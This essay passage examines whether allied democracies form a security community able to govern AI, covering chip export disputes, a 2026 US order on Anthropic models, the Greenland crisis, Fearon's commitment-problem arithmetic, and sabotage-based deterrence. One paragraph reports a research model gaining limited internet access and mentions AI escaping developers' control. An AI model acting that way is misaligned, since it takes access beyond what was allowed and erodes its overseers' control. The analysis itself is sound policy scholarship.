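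Some allies would also lose more than others. After American pressure contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. Reiners expects that Beijing would be willing to make an example of the Netherlands again if ASML stopped servicing Chinese factories. An American rule could thus lead China to punish an ally that had no vote on it. A coalition could compensate members for such losses, but the published accounts of the MATCH Act describe no such arrangement.

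Predictability is the weaker point. Reiners notes that the White House could decide how strictly to apply the law. To keep good relations with Xi Jinping, President Trump might well choose not to enforce its toughest parts, but a later president could reverse that at any time. Support for the bill also extends beyond one administration. The House version began with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors, according to a list published by FDD Action (2026), a group that endorsed the bill. Dutch and Japanese firms would have to plan around a rule that might go unenforced one year and be strictly enforced the next.

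### The June order on Anthropic's models

The same month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was public, while Mythos 5 was restricted, and the EU had just negotiated access to it. The order applied to Dutch and Japanese engineers as well as Chinese ones. Washington later reversed it.

There is a reasonable argument for restricting access first and deciding which allies to trust afterwards. A government that believes a model could help attackers break into its systems may not have time to list trusted foreigners, and access is easier to restore than to take back. The reversal also shows that the policy could be corrected. On this view, the order was a clumsy emergency measure, less serious than some things allies have forgiven in the past.

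Washington's June 2026 decision to cut off allies' access to Anthropic's models did more damage to predictability than the chip bill, the MATCH Act. The bill was debated publicly for months, and the Dutch had reason to expect a hearing because they had something Washington needed. They had much less to bargain with over Anthropic's models, because no European lab offers an equivalent. A government that lets an American model find vulnerabilities in its hospitals' software is trusting its ally, much as members of Adler and Barnett's ascendant communities do when they buy weapons. Such a government would have lost access to that model in June 2026.

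That places the international order at dysfunction. It would begin to look like decline if allies concluded that they could not safely rely on American models at all. The signs would be European governments paying more for weaker models they can run themselves, or keeping American systems out of essential services. Some of these signs are hard to interpret, because governments also build data centres and support local AI companies for ordinary commercial reasons. Allies have to plan for another order from Washington unless it promises to notify and consult them first, a promise that would require fairly little of Washington and reduce their incentive to move away from American models.

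### Greenland and the threat of force

The Greenland crisis of January 2026 was a different sort of dispute, over territory. Trump had long wanted the United States to own Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a NATO ally. Early in the month the White House said using the military was an option. Denmark and several other European countries sent small numbers of soldiers to the island for what they described as an exercise. On 17 January Trump threatened tariffs against eight European countries, including the Netherlands. Four days later, at Davos, he said he would not use force, and he dropped the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte.

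No shot was fired and the threat lasted only a few weeks, but it contradicted the central expectation in Deutsch's definition, which the disputes over chip tools and AI models had not done. It comes very close to denial, one of Koschut's stages of decay. Because it came before the MATCH Act and the June order, which both look milder, decay evidently does not have to proceed one stage at a time.

People's reactions are the best reason for thinking that the community survived. The Danish prime minister warned that an American attack on a NATO country would end the alliance, which is what one would expect from a government that still regarded the rule against force as binding. Polls that month found that very few Americans favoured taking the island by force. Deutsch was writing about groups of people, so American public opinion matters as well as the president's view. A norm can survive a leader's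 threat to break it if most others treat the threat as outrageous and the leader backs down.

But Deutsch asked for "real assurance", and withdrawing a threat does not immediately restore it. Denmark's military intelligence service had already observed in December 2025 that Washington no longer ruled out using force, even against allies. This threat also cannot be dismissed the way Shore dismissed the old North American war plans, because the political leadership itself made it in January 2026.

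Most pairs of likely members of an AI coalition, such as Japan and the Netherlands, expect peace with each other as firmly as ever. The doubt is about the United States, which is awkward because the United States would be the coalition's core.

Trump's threat against Greenland has also affected the chip dispute. In the spring, after he had withdrawn the threat, CSIS still listed "recurring threats to invade a NATO ally" among the reasons why closer cooperation on export controls was hard to justify at home. It added that allies might fear tariffs or the loss of weapons and intelligence if they didn't comply. The Dutch had been on the tariff list in January, and by April Congress was considering a bill that would give them 150 days to change their export rules. They had good reason to wonder what would happen if they refused, though nobody in The Hague expected an invasion.

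## Checking which dangers an expectation of peace covers

Deutsch's model fits the Greenland crisis well because two allied governments wanted the same territory. Many of the dangers people associate with advanced AI differ from this kind of conflict, so each should be checked for whether it is a dispute that members of a community could settle. An engineered pandemic is not a dispute, while a sudden shift in power can produce one that members could settle, though with unusual difficulty.

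### Promises a stronger state might break

War is costly, so two governments should nearly always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. They may bluff about their strength or resolve. They may also face a commitment problem. A state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later, so a declining state may prefer to fight now.

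In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders saw Russia's army growing and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans at Austria-Hungary's expense. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, though it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

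Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory. In each, a large, rapid shift in power can cause bargaining to fail. The shift has to exceed the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting.

A small example shows why speed matters. Two states divide one unit of something valuable in each of ten periods. Either can start a war, which fixes the shares from then on according to each state's chance of winning. War brings the same losses whenever it happens, and neither state discounts the future. The rising state's chance of winning is 0.5 today.

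Suppose the rising state's odds of winning a war will jump from 0.5 to 0.8 next period and stay there. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of ten units, or 5, minus the cost of war. To avoid war, the rising state can offer at most all of today's unit. After that, it will be strong enough to leave its rival only what a war would bring, which is 0.2 of the remaining nine units, or 1.8, minus the same cost. Before costs, waiting is therefore worth 2.8 and fighting is worth 5, so the declining state attacks.

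If the odds rise by only 0.03 a period, fighting now is still worth 5. Waiting is worth today's unit plus 0.47 of nine units, or 5.23. The declining state keeps the peace, even though the odds against it will reach 0.77 by the last period. In general, it prefers war now if:

(periods left after this one) × (rise in the odds next period) > the rising state's current odds

The jump gives 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, far above 0.5, while the small steps give 9 × 0.03 = 0.27, below it. The cost of war does not affect the comparison because it lowers both totals equally, but this holds only while a later war would still be worth fighting. If war cost more than 4 units, the declining state would do better to take today's single unit, and even the jump would not cause a war.

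This game excludes trust, because Fearon's states understand each other's motives perfectly and each presses whatever advantage it has. Members of a security community, in Adler and Barnett's sense, believe that a stronger partner will hold back. In the example, the declining state would have to trust its rival to hand over 2.2 units more than anyone could force it to. That is a lot to ask, but governments do treat friends differently. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), but they made no such plans for France's.

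Fearon also suggests a remedy that needs less trust. A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers once did when they compensated each other for territorial gains. Sharing chips and models within a coalition, as Amodei proposes, might work the same way. The June order did the opposite by cutting allies off from Anthropic's models.

### How quickly AI could shift power

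Canada and the United States needed decades of quiet to build trust, and AI is changing much faster than that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

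The trend holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain.

They also describe only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models came closer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with two companies' internal data. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

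Even very fast AI progress need not create a commitment problem, because that requires one country to gain power relative to another. If one country always stays 3.6 months behind another on METR's trend, its models can always manage tasks about half as long as the other's can.

That could happen if a leading lab used AI to speed up its own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study of this at Anthropic, which found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If labs in one country sped up and the others did not, a lead of months could soon matter much more than it does now.

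An allied government would find it hard to tell how fast the balance was moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. That was a reasonable commercial precaution, but it meant that a government in Tokyo or The Hague would have had to take METR's conclusions largely on faith.

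### Would a lead in AI decide a war?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection published in September 2025 by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors disagree about where the danger lies in the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes mainly from a long period in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

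In the most reassuring chapter, Fearon argues that AGI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape it, a country would need to destroy all of an opponent's weapons at once or block nearly every one launched. The attack would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance, and the opponent could add decoys, hide submarines or smuggle in small bombs. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon concludes that nothing about getting to AGI first justifies panic.

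In terms of the example, nuclear weapons raise the cost of war above 4 units. But most of the countries likely to join a democratic coalition have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from such countries.

These allies are still unlikely to start a preventive war, because the United States could already defeat nearly all of them. If its chance of defeating an ally is 0.99, that chance can rise by only 0.01, and 9 × 0.01 is 0.09, far below 0.99. An ally in that position has nothing to gain by fighting early. The fear that Fearon described in 1995 remains, which is fear of the peace a weaker state will have to accept. For an American ally, that peace might mean worse terms on trade, data or access to models, and an expectation of peaceful change does not protect it from those.

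The danger of a preventive attack is more serious between the United States and China. Karl Mueller, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Fearon may be right about nuclear retaliation, but that may not reassure a government that thinks its rival is about to escape such retaliation. Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate, and offering the other side something better than attacking. Threats are hard to use here because the victim of a cyberattack or sabotage may not know whom to punish.

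Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of sabotage anyway. They argue that if one state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. In their view, this threat should deter any state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend clear rules about escalation, more openness about data centres, and building data centres far from cities.

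Members of a security community could hardly use sabotage against each other. Deutsch's definition excludes only large-scale physical force, so a hidden cyberattack might comply with it, but few governments would feel "real assurance" about an ally that sabotaged their laboratories. If the United States ran a reckless AI project, its allies would therefore have fewer ways to stop it than China would. They could object, or withhold something the United States needed, such as Dutch chipmaking tools.

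### When the United States overtook Britain

Britain is the standard counterexample to the view that shifts in power lead to war. The American economy became larger than Britain's in the 1870s, and in 1922 Britain formally accepted naval equality. In 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote privately that Britain could once have reduced American power by intervening in the Civil War, and that a nation does not get such a chance twice. He understood the logic of preventive war, yet Britain gave up its claim to share control of a Central American canal and brought its garrisons home from Canada.

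Trust may explain this, as may Britain's growing worry about Germany. But the shift also took about fifty years, so the arithmetic in the example would have predicted peace too. The case shows that a great power can decline without fighting, but not whether friendship would have survived a sudden change.

The atomic bomb is a better test. In 1945 the United States suddenly gained an enormous military advantage over its closest allies, and none of them thought of attacking it. But in 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb. Britain decided to build its own and tested it in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. If AI follows this pattern, allies should remain at peace, while the weaker ones spend heavily on substitutes for what the leader will not share.

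### Dangers with no opponent

A laboratory accident can happen, or an AI system can escape its developers' control, without any disagreement between governments. Peace among the members of a coalition may make such dangers easier to discuss, but it does not directly prevent them. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident caused no dispute between states, and the company itself decided to pause.

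Pandemics are the clearest case of a danger that an expectation of peace between states does not cover. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon worries less about great-power war than about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological weapons. Deterrence works poorly against such people, and agreements between states do not bind them. If anyone could build and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one person in eight billion would try.

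The expectation of peace among European states did little to make them share medical supplies at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 nobody expected a war between Germany and Italy, yet Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and protective suits, even to other EU members, and France took control of its own mask supplies. Italy had asked for masks through the EU's disaster-response system, and at first no other member offered any.

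Cooperation recovered within weeks. The European Commission required permits for exports outside the EU and pressed governments to let supplies move within it. Germany lifted its ban on sales to other members, and German hospitals took in patients from Italy and France. In April the Commission's president apologised to Italy. Later that year the Commission bought vaccines for all 27 countries.

The recovery is encouraging, but it depended on the EU having a common market, a body with the authority to police it, and money to spend. Deutsch required none of these of a pluralistic community. A looser coalition would have to negotiate them during the emergency unless it had set them up in advance. The first two weeks also matter more for some dangers than for others, because hospitals can still use masks that arrive late, while a rule adopted after an AI model is public does little to control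 it.

### Who should agree on the safeguards?

Ryan bases his criticism of Amodei's coalition on dangers of this kind. A pathogen designed with an AI model would infect people regardless of their government's alliances, and a loss of control over AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. He argues that a closed group cannot check what is happening in the countries it leaves out, and that those countries have little reason to obey rules they didn't help write. Many developing countries would be especially exposed, because their cyberdefences are weak and their hospitals can't cope with a surge of patients. Ryan notes that Amodei mentions these countries once in his essay, as recipients of benefits.

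Ryan's preferred model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were meant for rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next big advance, with the most exposed states playing a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

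Ryan admits that inspection is hard. In 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of negotiations on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. He takes this as a reason to start early. It is also the best evidence for the opposing view, that governments which trust each other can agree on safeguards sooner because they already share intelligence and need less proof before they act. With AI time horizons doubling every few months, a good rule adopted by a few countries this year may be worth more than a better one adopted by 190 countries in 2036.

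That reply seems right for safeguards inside laboratories. Most of the strongest closed models come from American companies, so a handful of governments could require testing and containment without waiting for the UN. The reply is much weaker for dangers that spread through published models, since some of the best of those are Chinese. Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, expects this kind of problem to get worse. In *We Will Need to Be Lucky* (2026), he predicts a world with several centres of power, each looking after itself and taking little responsibility for shared problems.

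Governments could also choose partners based on what those partners control, whether or not they trust them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, propose a "cartel" of leading AI states and companies that would enforce common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. The group of nuclear suppliers that first met in 1975 is a precedent. It had only seven members, including the Soviet Union.

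Brundage's chapter offers a way to extend such standards to outsiders. Suppliers could make access to advanced chips conditional on safety rules and audits, and stop exports to any company or country that broke the rules. This would give a small group of suppliers real influence over countries that want their chips. They would have less influence over China, which is building its own chip industry. The exposed countries Ryan worries about would still be customers with no vote on the rules.
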